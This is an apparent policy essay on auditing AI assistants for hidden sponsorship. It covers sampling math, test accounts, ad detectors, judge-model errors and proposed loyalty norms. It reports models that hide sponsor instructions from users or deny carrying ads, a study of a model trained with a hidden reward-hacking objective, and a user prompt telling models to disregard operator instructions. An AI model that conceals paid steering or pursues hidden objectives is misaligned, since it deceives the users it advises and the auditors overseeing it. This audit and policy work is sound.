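The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked ChatGPT to favour a product unless they have access to its training data or fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behaviour). It is largely right that users cannot establish the cause of a slant without this access, but outsiders can sometimes measure the slant itself.

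### Finding a baseline

The basic method is to ask the same questions many times of two versions of an assistant, one that may be sponsored and one that is not. Auditors should test both versions over the same days, because companies often change their models without announcing it.

The hard part is finding an unsponsored version. The group could question the model the operator built on, much as New York Times reporters used the business version of Grok. But the operator's system prompt probably contains many instructions unrelated to Halden, any of which could change the recommendations.

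ChatGPT poses a similar problem. OpenAI shows no ads on its more expensive plans, but *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) finds that response quality differs between free and paid tiers, so a difference in their answers would not prove that ads were responsible. It would be better to compare two Free accounts, one of which has opted out of ads, though this would still miss a preference that OpenAI had trained into the model behind both accounts.

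Comparing answers before and after a company starts selling ads is weaker still. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that ChatGPT's treatment of brands began to change on 1 December 2025 and calls this a "smoking gun". But OpenAI also moved staff from advertising to improving ChatGPT that month, which could have changed the answers too. The data may show a real change, but the timing does not establish a link to advertising.

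Outsiders can sometimes become sponsors themselves to test whether payment causes an assistant to favor a product. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), researchers spent more than $8,500 on their own Facebook ads to learn how Facebook chose who saw them. An auditor could pick half the products on a list at random, buy ChatGPT ads for them, and check whether ChatGPT began to recommend them more often than the other half. This would be a fairly direct test of OpenAI's promise of "answer independence". It would not uncover a private deal like Halden's, because an auditor cannot buy the same deal.

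### How many answers to collect

A model can recommend a Halden one minute and a Mirel the next, so auditors need enough answers to distinguish steering from chance. A standard formula gives the number for each version of the assistant:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of answers that recommend the product at baseline, and p₂ is the share with sponsorship. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so the auditor will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

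| Share recommending the product | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 21% | about 25,600 |
| Rises from 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
| Rises from 20% to 32% | about 210 |
| Rises from 20% to 40% | about 80 |

A volunteer could detect the largest of these effects in an afternoon. Detecting the smallest would take more than 50,000 answers in total. Even a one-point shift, though, could be worth a lot to a sponsor if the assistant has millions of users.

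The formula is for testing one suspected brand. If the group checks 100 unsponsored brands, it should expect about five false alarms. It could use one batch of answers to pick a suspect and a fresh batch to test it, or it could divide the 5 per cent threshold by 100, which raises the number of answers needed to detect a five-point effect from 1,090 to about 2,600. It should also ask many different questions, since 1,090 answers about quiet dishwashers show little about how the assistant answers questions about cheap ones.

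### Test accounts and donated conversations

An assistant may steer some users and not others. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes two ways to study such differences: recruiting real users or inventing them ("sock puppets"). According to the paper, either method can suffer from limited visibility and unrepresentative samples.

Invented users are easier to control. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok ads, gave each account a duplicate with the same name, age and behaviour. Any difference between duplicates is due to chance, so an auditor can treat a difference between other accounts as suspicious only if it is larger. The study also ran more than a dozen devices at once, so that a new advertising campaign would affect all the accounts together. It used each device's price as a stand-in for the user's income.

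The main weakness of an invented user is its short history. When personalisation is on, OpenAI can choose ads using signals from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, and a week-old account has few of them. This problem would be worse for a companion, since an auditor can't easily fake two years of personal disclosures. A dishonest company might also learn to recognise test accounts and give them answers without hidden sponsorship.

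Donated conversations come from people with real histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain and donate 138,000 ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It cautions that its participants were active, digitally literate users recruited through a crowdsourcing site, and that the sample misses people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

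These projects stopped collecting conversations in January and February 2026, about when OpenAI began testing ads in the United States. Researchers could use the conversations as a record of ChatGPT's answers before it had ads, though the model has changed since.

A donated conversation has no baseline, because it happened only once. Auditors can create one by asking the user's questions again under controlled conditions. The Princeton midterm audit did something similar on participants' own accounts, with memory on and off. People may be least willing to donate their conversations with companions, which are the ones researchers know least about.

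### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the first detailed study of ads in ChatGPT. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts for invented users of different incomes and races, based on the demographics of real neighbourhoods. They used 335 prompts to generate more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

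That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. SE Ranking found ads on about 26 per cent of its prompts in July, but it used only commercial prompts, which may explain much of the gap. Retailers and information companies placed roughly 57 per cent of the ads that Lurie and colleagues collected. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and they were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI says they should be.

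Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so a $20,000 difference multiplies the odds by about 0.67. If an account from a poorer neighbourhood saw ads in 3 per cent of its conversations, one from a neighbourhood $20,000 richer would see them in about 2 per cent. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

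*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. The income pattern does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people, because the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, or advertisers may have bid more for some audiences. The Facebook researchers found that competition between advertisers could skew who saw an ad without anyone intending it. Some of their ads about hip-hop reached an audience more than 85 per cent Black, and some about country music reached one more than 80 per cent white, although they had targeted both the same way.

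Lurie and colleagues studied the ads beside the answers, so their results cannot show whether advertising changed the answers. To test that, they would have had to compare answers to the same questions with and without ads.

SE Ranking's data are slightly more relevant. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the advertiser was not among the answer's sources in 96.37 per cent of ad placements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) gives the overlap as 3.63 per cent for ChatGPT and 11.53 per cent for Google's AI Mode. Neither overlap figure measures influence without an ad-free baseline. A low overlap is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out influence, because an answer can favour a company without citing its website. A higher overlap doesn't prove influence, because a company that sells dishwashers is both a likely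 advertiser and a sensible source on dishwashers.

Studies of ads in ChatGPT also go out of date quickly. Two months after Lurie and colleagues published theirs, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. An archive of ads would help researchers keep up. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of the context hints that advertisers write, cites a "ChatGPT Ads Library" on a personal GitHub page. If an archive recorded when each campaign began, auditors could check whether answers changed at the same time. But it can contain only ads that somebody recognised as ads, so it would miss an unlabelled mention within an answer.

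### Software that looks for woven ads

Auditors who collect thousands of answers need software to choose which ones to read. Schmidt and colleagues did some of the earliest work on this in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They built a collection of 11,303 answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, with ads that GPT-4 had inserted into 6,401 of them. They trained small language models to judge whether one sentence would normally follow another in an answer without ads. The best models found more than 90 per cent of the ads, and more than 90 per cent of the answers they flagged did contain one. Larger models not trained for the task did worse.

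An advertiser who knows about such detectors can change the style of its ads. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on a newer collection of answers, then had language models rewrite the ads in different styles. An overt ad praises the product openly, while a covert one might mention it as one option among several. Both kinds could appeal to reason or emotion. The table shows the share of ads that six of the detectors found.

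| Detector | Ads in the style it was trained on | Covert, rational ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging sentence pairs | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging sentence pairs | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, judging sentence pairs | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, using which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

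Performance falls because the detectors partly learn how a particular set of ads is worded. For the covert style, the researchers told the models to hide the promotion and not to begin it with stock phrases such as "consider" or "for those". This left few cues for a detector that relied on enthusiasm or those phrases. Nearly every detector did better on overt ads than covert ones, and most did better on emotional ads than rational ones.

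The most reliable detector checked whether each word belonged to the product's name, the advertiser's name or the rest of the ad. An ad-blocking browser extension would ideally use a lighter detector that could run on an ordinary phone or laptop, but the lightest detectors were also the most brittle.

These figures look better than they would in practice, because 31 per cent of the test answers contained an ad. Suppose only 1 per cent of a real assistant's answers contained an ad, and every ad was of the hardest kind. In 100,000 answers, the best detector would find 989 of the 1,000 ads and raise roughly 220 false alarms. The random forest would find 430 and raise about 5,300, so an auditor would have to read about 13 flagged answers to find one ad.

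The researchers inserted all these ads themselves because there is no public collection of real ones. They used only the insertion method, which leaves most of the original answer in place. If a system prompt leads the dishwasher assistant to omit the Mirel, there may be no promotional sentence to detect. A detector also can't show whether anyone paid for a mention, so a flagged answer is only a reason to investigate further.

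### Mistakes in the audit itself

Auditors often use a second model as a judge to read and classify the answers, but this can go badly wrong. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' flight, study-service and payday-loan tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI. When they first built the tests from the published description, they made three mistakes that produced plausible but false results.

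One mistake was to limit the judge to 64 tokens. It used all of them on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as "unclear". The share of replies recommending the sponsored flight came out as 4.7 per cent, when the researchers expected about 65. Another mistake was that the software read the wrong data field for some models' answers and stored blank replies, which made those models seem less likely to mention a sponsor than they were.

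The remaining mistake was showing the judge the model's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured concealment rate was only 3 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original study. A company could have cited the lower figure in good faith to claim that its assistant disclosed sponsorships.

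Fixing these mistakes did not make the judges agree. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from the open models:

| Judge | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 5% |

The first column covers the flight test, and the second covers the test in which the user had already chosen another airline. Judges agreed fairly well on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was at least 0.78 for every pair of judges. They agreed less on whether a reply concealed the sponsorship, with kappa ranging from 0.14 to 0.56. Two of the judges found almost the same overall rate of concealment, 33 and 34 per cent, but often disagreed about which replies concealed the sponsorship.

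An auditor should be wary of a headline such as "the assistant hides its sponsors a third of the time", because the judge that scored the replies may be too strict or too lenient. Comparing two versions of an assistant with the same judge is safer, since the judge will often err in the same direction on both. The auditor should also read a sample by hand, keep every reply and publish the code. Repeating the audit later may still give a different result. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often in the replication than in the original study, and the researchers think OpenAI had probably changed the model.

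### What users can do themselves

Maier and colleagues also tested four short requests that a traveller could add to her question about flights. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
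| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone worked almost as well on the open models, so the table may have contributed little. Someone who wants a quiet, reliable dishwasher can't give a similar instruction, because no single number measures what they want.

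Such requests also may not work against stronger instructions. The system prompts in the test only asked the models to favour certain airlines, but an operator could order its model to include only sponsors in any table, or to describe the rivals' schedules as unacceptable. Companies train models to prioritise system prompts over users' requests, so the model might well follow the operator if the two conflict directly. Maier and colleagues did not test such a conflict. Even with the mild instructions, one IBM model still recommended the sponsored flight 8 per cent of the time after the request for a table.

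The researchers also did not try the requests on people in financial trouble. In their version of the payday-loan test, the open models promoted the lenders in 95.8 per cent of replies and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers doubt that someone in financial trouble would stop to compare offers.

Asking the assistant whether it is sponsored is even less reliable. The chatbot in the experiment by Tang and colleagues denied carrying ads. ChatGPT can be wrong about ads even without instructions to lie, and AdExchanger reported that OpenAI had disowned ChatGPT's answer about where a user's ads were. A model has information about a commercial arrangement only if that information was in its input or its training.

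### Looking inside the company

If a regulator obtained the operator's records, it could look for the cause of the slant towards Halden in several places.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to favour Halden | A preference learned in training |
| Retrieval scores | A boost for Halden's pages | The reason for the boost |
| Training data | Examples that reward praise of Halden | A slant spread thinly over millions of examples |
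| Contracts | What Halden pays for | Whether the payment changed any answers |

No single record is enough to prove hidden sponsorship. With the system prompt, the regulator could delete the line about Halden and ask the same questions again to see whether the line changed the answers. Even if it did, the operator might say that it wrote the line because its staff preferred Halden's machines. That defence would be hard to believe if the contract promised Halden more recommendations and an employee added the line the day after both sides signed. The regulator should also check that the system it inspects gives the same answers as the one the public uses, since the operator could hand over a version without the sponsored instructions.

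A preference built in by training is harder to find, because there may be no written instruction to delete. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover one. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting the reward models' supposed biases. One invented bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model therefore added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong, much as it might if a chocolate maker had paid for placement.

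Four teams then investigated the model without being told what its objective was. Three could examine the training data and the model's internal workings, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, as an outside auditor would, and failed to find it. One team's failure doesn't prove that questioning alone can never succeed. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden objective, whereas an auditor of a commercial assistant wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

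## Proposed norms and their limits

An audit can show that a payment changed an assistant's answers, but someone still has to decide which payments to allow. Proposals range from banning all ads in conversations to legally requiring companies to be loyal to their users.

### No advertising in conversations

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues against even labelled ads beside a chat. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude concerns sensitive or deeply personal subjects. If a user can't sleep, an assistant without ads can explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Ads beside the answer also reward the company for keeping people chatting, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic warns that advertising tends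 to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Consistent with this, OpenAI began loosening its rules on health ads within months of launching them.

A ban on ads would most hurt people who cannot afford a subscription. OpenAI says ads help pay for the infrastructure behind its free and low-cost plans. Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business contracts instead, and accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently. So far, ads bring in little per person. In August, OpenAI's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in October, although many of them saw no ads. If the company reached its goal of $100 billion by 2030 with the same number of users, ads would bring in about $83 per user, which would be much harder to replace.

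An ad-free service can still carry commercial influence. Qiu and Mei point out that outsiders can steer such a service through the pages it retrieves. Companion apps funded by subscriptions also have a reason to keep people attached. Anthropic's ad-free policy is voluntary and helps set Claude apart from ChatGPT. The company says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the policy.

### Ads kept apart from answers

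OpenAI's approach keeps the advertising revenue and tries to remove the conflict of interest by separating ads from answers, as a newspaper separates its advertising staff from its reporters. The user can see the ad and ignore it. Early in its test, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the separation works, because trust would also be unaffected if ads influenced answers and nobody noticed.

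Users have to trust, without proof, that ads are kept separate from answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box when ChatGPT's strength is personal conversation. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Ed Markey's office (2026) argued that ads in a personalised conversation differ fundamentally from ads beside search results.

The Stern Center suggests that regulators require regular independent audits, require companies to separate the staff who optimise ads from those who align the model, and ban paid influence over answers. Separate teams would make it harder to alter answers quietly for an advertiser. They would protect less against pressure from management, since both teams could report to the same executive with the same revenue target.

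### Woven ads with labels

One argument for labelled woven ads is that people have limited time and may benefit when an assistant mentions a relevant product. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can help users in this way. Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2026) already allows labelled promotion in one sensitive setting, conversations with mental health chatbots. The state can fine a company $2,500 for each offence, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025).

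A disclosure label can mark only what is in the answer, but someone may have paid to have information left out. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) adds that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms.

Qiu and Mei propose a stricter test than whether sponsored content is labelled. It must be possible to find out that a sponsor intervened, identify which part of the process it affected, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. Users or auditors must also be able to discount, refuse or reverse the effect. A company that adds one labelled sentence to a finished answer could pass, because it could let the user open the original. An instruction to favour a sponsor throughout the answer would usually fail, because no original exists. A rule based on this test could therefore allow labelled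 insertions and prohibit such instructions, though Qiu and Mei do not propose this rule themselves.

### No promotion by companions or to minors

Senator Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* would stop companies from configuring a chatbot to advertise to anyone they know is under 18. It would also prohibit a recommendation to a minor if a financial tie to the seller materially affects the recommendation's credibility, and it would let parents sue. The bill does not rely on labels, which is sensible because labels did little to help minors recognise ads in earlier research. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously in August 2026, according to Markey's office, but it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

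To protect children, a company has to work out which users are children. The Record describes criticism of a stricter bill, the GUARD Act, which would make everyone prove their age before talking to an AI companion. Users might have to hand over identity documents, biometric data or financial details. Civil liberties groups expect that fines of up to $100,000 would lead companies to block minors from even basic AI tools. Markey's bill instead depends on what a company knows about a user's age, including what the circumstances fairly imply. This is less intrusive but will miss some children.

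A ban on paid promotion by AI companions to users of any age would not require age checks. The case for a ban is inferred from thin evidence on users' attachment to companions, and a ban could make free companions scarcer. A ban that covered only what the character says would do less damage, because the app could still show labelled ads in a separate box. Few companies would lose existing income, because there is little sign that sponsors now pay for what companions say.

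### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to serve another person's interests. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, argues that some online companies should have similar duties. Fiduciaries such as doctors, lawyers and accountants learn sensitive information about their clients and may not use it against them. People also have to trust online companies with sensitive information, so the law could forbid those companies from using it against their users, whatever the terms of service say.

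Balkin, a law professor at Yale, thinks this approach could survive a free-speech challenge in the United States, an argument he developed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A lawyer generally has no constitutional right to reveal a client's secret, even though a stranger who learns a secret may have a right to reveal it. Under Balkin's proposal, the duties would depend on the service and on how much trust and dependence it encourages, so Google would not be treated exactly like a psychotherapist. The duties might also be looser where a business relies on trade secrets. He also discusses Jonathan Zittrain's suggestion that companies could volunteer for fiduciary status in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

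Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that giving online platforms fiduciary duties to their users would achieve what supporters hope. Their main example is Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. What is good for users is often bad for shareholders, and because Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, it has little financial reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also note that a doctor needs personal information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook could connect people without tracking them across the internet, and that many users do not understand what they have agreed to. They think the free-speech advantage supporters promise is probably illusory, and they fear that fiduciary language would distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market power.

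*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2020) replies that the conflict with shareholders is illusory. Delaware company law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, directors who deliberately broke that duty could be liable even if doing so raised profits. Tuch adds that financial companies already owe duties to clients while having interests of their own, and that the temptation to put those interests first is a reason to impose such duties. He concedes that supporters need to specify the duties before anyone can tell whether a company's business model would survive them.

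Some of the critique applies less strongly to AI assistants. An assistant gives individual advice, as a lawyer does, and often needs personal details to do it well. But a free assistant that depends on advertisers has the same financial problem as Facebook, and a duty of loyalty would not reduce the number of people one company can influence. Marks observes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but never became established in law.

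### Loyal agents

Newer proposals address what an assistant does for its user as well as what it does with the user's data. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company takes on duties when it designs a system to behave like a personal adviser. An assistant funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when someone asked about small-business loans. Grok could warn people who ask about Elon Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about its owner. If a conflict of interest were harmful enough, the assistant could decline to answer. Erickson acknowledges that a tool such as a hammer owes nobody loyalty, but says the duty can rest on the companies that design and run the assistant.

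*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret system prompt instructions that conflict with the user's could violate the principle of loyalty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would extend the principle to conflicts between the user's interests and the company's own interests in engagement, retention and revenue, which matters for companion apps.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty for companies whose agents act on a user's behalf. It has four parts:

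- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

One proposal for a duty of loyalty to users would start with health and finance, where companies already manage duties to both clients and shareholders. Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty, because courts probably would not find it in existing agency law. The proposal would not leave enforcement to private lawsuits, since users rarely notice disloyal steering and usually lose too little to sue.

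Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would turn some of these ideas into law. The June draft covers agents that people authorise to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Such an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising, and it would have to keep records that the user could see. Users could not waive these protections. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that some of the privacy and security arrangements the bill depends on did not yet exist.

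Also, the draft's ban on actions that benefit "the custodial user agent" may not cover secret commissions, because the draft defines that agent as software and a commission goes to the company. A separate ban on acting against the user's reasonable expectations might still cover them.

Loyalty can be hard to define. Someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than she expected, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no provision on who bears the loss. A loyal assistant could also become overbearing. Erickson thinks an assistant asked for advice about vapes should warn the user of the risks without acting as a moral authority. A rule against secret conflicts of interest avoids much of this difficulty, because a court can check for a hidden commission without deciding which hotel was best.

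Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) found that none of the consumer terms it surveyed expressly accepted such duties. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* suggests testing loyalty through independent audits and simulations that place an agent in a controlled test environment.

### Seven norms for disclosure and audit

The table combines existing proposals into one set of norms. The last column contains inferences from the experiments and audits, not anyone's published proposal.

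| Norm | Who requires or proposes something similar | What the evidence suggests adding |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose payment at the point of recommendation | The FTC; Genasci Smith and colleagues; Erickson | Say that the payment may affect the whole answer, including remarks about rivals |
| Answer truthfully when a user asks about sponsorship | Magaziner's House bill | Give the model the information it needs to answer |
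| Do not use emotional disclosures for selling | Utah, for ads in mental health chatbots | Cover all assistants and companions, and the company's own products |
| Publish instructions on political topics | An inference from the changes to Grok | Include old versions and the date of each change |
| Keep a searchable archive of ads | The EU, for the largest online platforms | Include the targeting hints and the dates of each campaign |
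| Keep records of sponsors' instructions | Magaziner's bill, which requires a register of commercial arrangements | Save the exact wording and any boost to a sponsor's pages |
| Give independent auditors access | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights; Consumer Reports | Let auditors run the system with and without the sponsor's instruction |

Another Utah rule requires a business that uses generative AI with a consumer to disclose it if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). A similar rule on sponsorship should treat ordinary questions, such as "are you just trying to sell me this?", as requests for disclosure. If the model has no information about payments, it should say that it doesn't know, because a confident "no" could be false.

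The norm on emotional disclosures needs an exception for when the user asks for a recommendation. If someone says that grief is keeping her awake and asks for help choosing a mattress, the assistant can use what she said to help her choose. It should not bring up mattresses because she mentioned her grief, or use her grief to make an offer harder to refuse.

### A shopping assistant paid by commission

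In the dishwasher example, Halden pays the operator $56 per sale, and the operator uses the system prompt to make the assistant favour the $700 Halden over the $520 Mirel. The disclosure norm would require a sentence disclosing this before the recommendation, which would give the shopper a reason to doubt the remark about the Mirel's fiddly controls. If the operator left the sentence out, auditors could find the instruction in the operator's records and test its effect.

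Even with full disclosure, she might trust the advice too much and pay $180 more than she needed to. A duty of loyalty could prohibit the instruction itself, but the leading proposals might not cover this case. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health and finance, and Warner's draft applies to agents that act on large platforms, not to an assistant that only gives advice.

The operator could also avoid writing an instruction by giving the model a detailed brochure for the Halden and only two lines about the Mirel, which might lead the model to favour the Halden. Auditors would therefore have to examine the product data as well as the system prompt. None of the seven norms would cover Halden influencing the assistant through its own web pages without the operator's knowledge.

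### A companion that sells a subscription

Suppose a man tells Orla, Fernway's companion character, that Sundays have been hard since his divorce. The next Sunday evening, Orla says she wishes they could talk longer, and that they could if he bought the $15 monthly plan.

A ban on third-party promotion would not cover this offer because Fernway is selling its own product. Disclosure would add little, since the user already knows that Fernway gets the $15. The norm on emotional disclosures applies if Fernway used his remark to decide when to make the offer or how to word it. Its records might show a rule that triggers the offer when a user seems lonely. If he were under 18 and Fernway knew it, Markey's bill would probably prohibit the offer as advertising.

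But Fernway may have no such rule. If Fernway trained Orla on conversations that led to sales, Orla could have learned to make offers when people are sad, and the records would show only a sales target. Auditors could test for this by running the same script for many invented users, with and without the remark about Sundays. Orla could also say "I'd miss you" to everyone, which would pressure lonely people without using anything they disclosed.

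A stronger rule would bar the companion character from selling anything. Fernway could instead offer the plan on an ordinary screen with a price and a button. The user could still buy it, which matters because the companion may help him. The rule is an inference from the evidence on emotional appeals, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce purchases people regret.

### A provider that favours a policy

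Suppose a provider wants fewer restrictions on data centres. It instructs its model to answer questions about them by emphasising jobs and mentioning water and electricity use only briefly. Nobody has paid for this, so the ad archive has no record of it, and the model's output would be accurate if it denied having a sponsor in the ordinary sense.

If providers had to publish their political instructions, journalists could compare answers before and after an instruction appeared, as the New York Times did with Grok. Most users would never read the published instructions, so a short notice in the answer would protect them better. A vague instruction to "emphasise economic growth" could have much the same effect as an explicitly political one while attracting less attention. A preference trained into the model might leave no instruction to publish, and auditors could easily miss it.

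A law requiring balanced answers about data centres would face the same objection as the FTC's proposal, that it gives officials power over political content. A duty to publish instructions is safer, because a regulator only has to check whether the published text matches the text in use. But someone still has to define "political", and a government could leave its own favoured subjects out of the definition. It could also use the published instructions to find companies to threaten.

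Publishing every system prompt in full would make a definition unnecessary. Companies should also publish governments' demands to change answers, since a government can be a sponsor. But a government that censors AI models can also forbid companies to reveal its demands, so this norm would be weakest under such governments, where people need it most.

### What the norms would cost

A system prompt can contain work that competitors would like to copy and safety instructions that attackers would like to study. Companies could publish any political instructions and the existence of each sponsorship, and show auditors the rest in confidence. The public would then have to trust the auditors. Warner's draft addresses a similar problem by barring the FTC from recognising a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform.

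Audits can also threaten privacy. An auditor who reads people's conversations with Orla would learn the secrets the norms are supposed to protect. Auditors can instead examine records of sponsors' instructions, which need not contain anything a user wrote, and do much of their testing with invented users, though not for steering that depends on years of conversation. Letting users tell an agent to delete its records, as Warner's draft does, protects their privacy but could destroy evidence that the agent steered a purchase.

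A small operator can add a disclosure sentence and save old system prompts at almost no cost, but may not be able to afford a public archive or regular audits. The 50,000-user threshold in Magaziner's bill is reasonable for a small shop's assistant, but a companion app with 40,000 devoted users could do more harm than a shopping assistant with a million. A compromise could follow Balkin's principle that duties should depend on trust and dependence, not size. Every operator would have to disclose payments, answer truthfully, keep records and avoid using emotional disclosures to sell. Archives and routine audits would apply to large services and to companions of any size, with lighter audits for the smallest. Providers could further reduce the burden by automatically saving each operator's system prompts.
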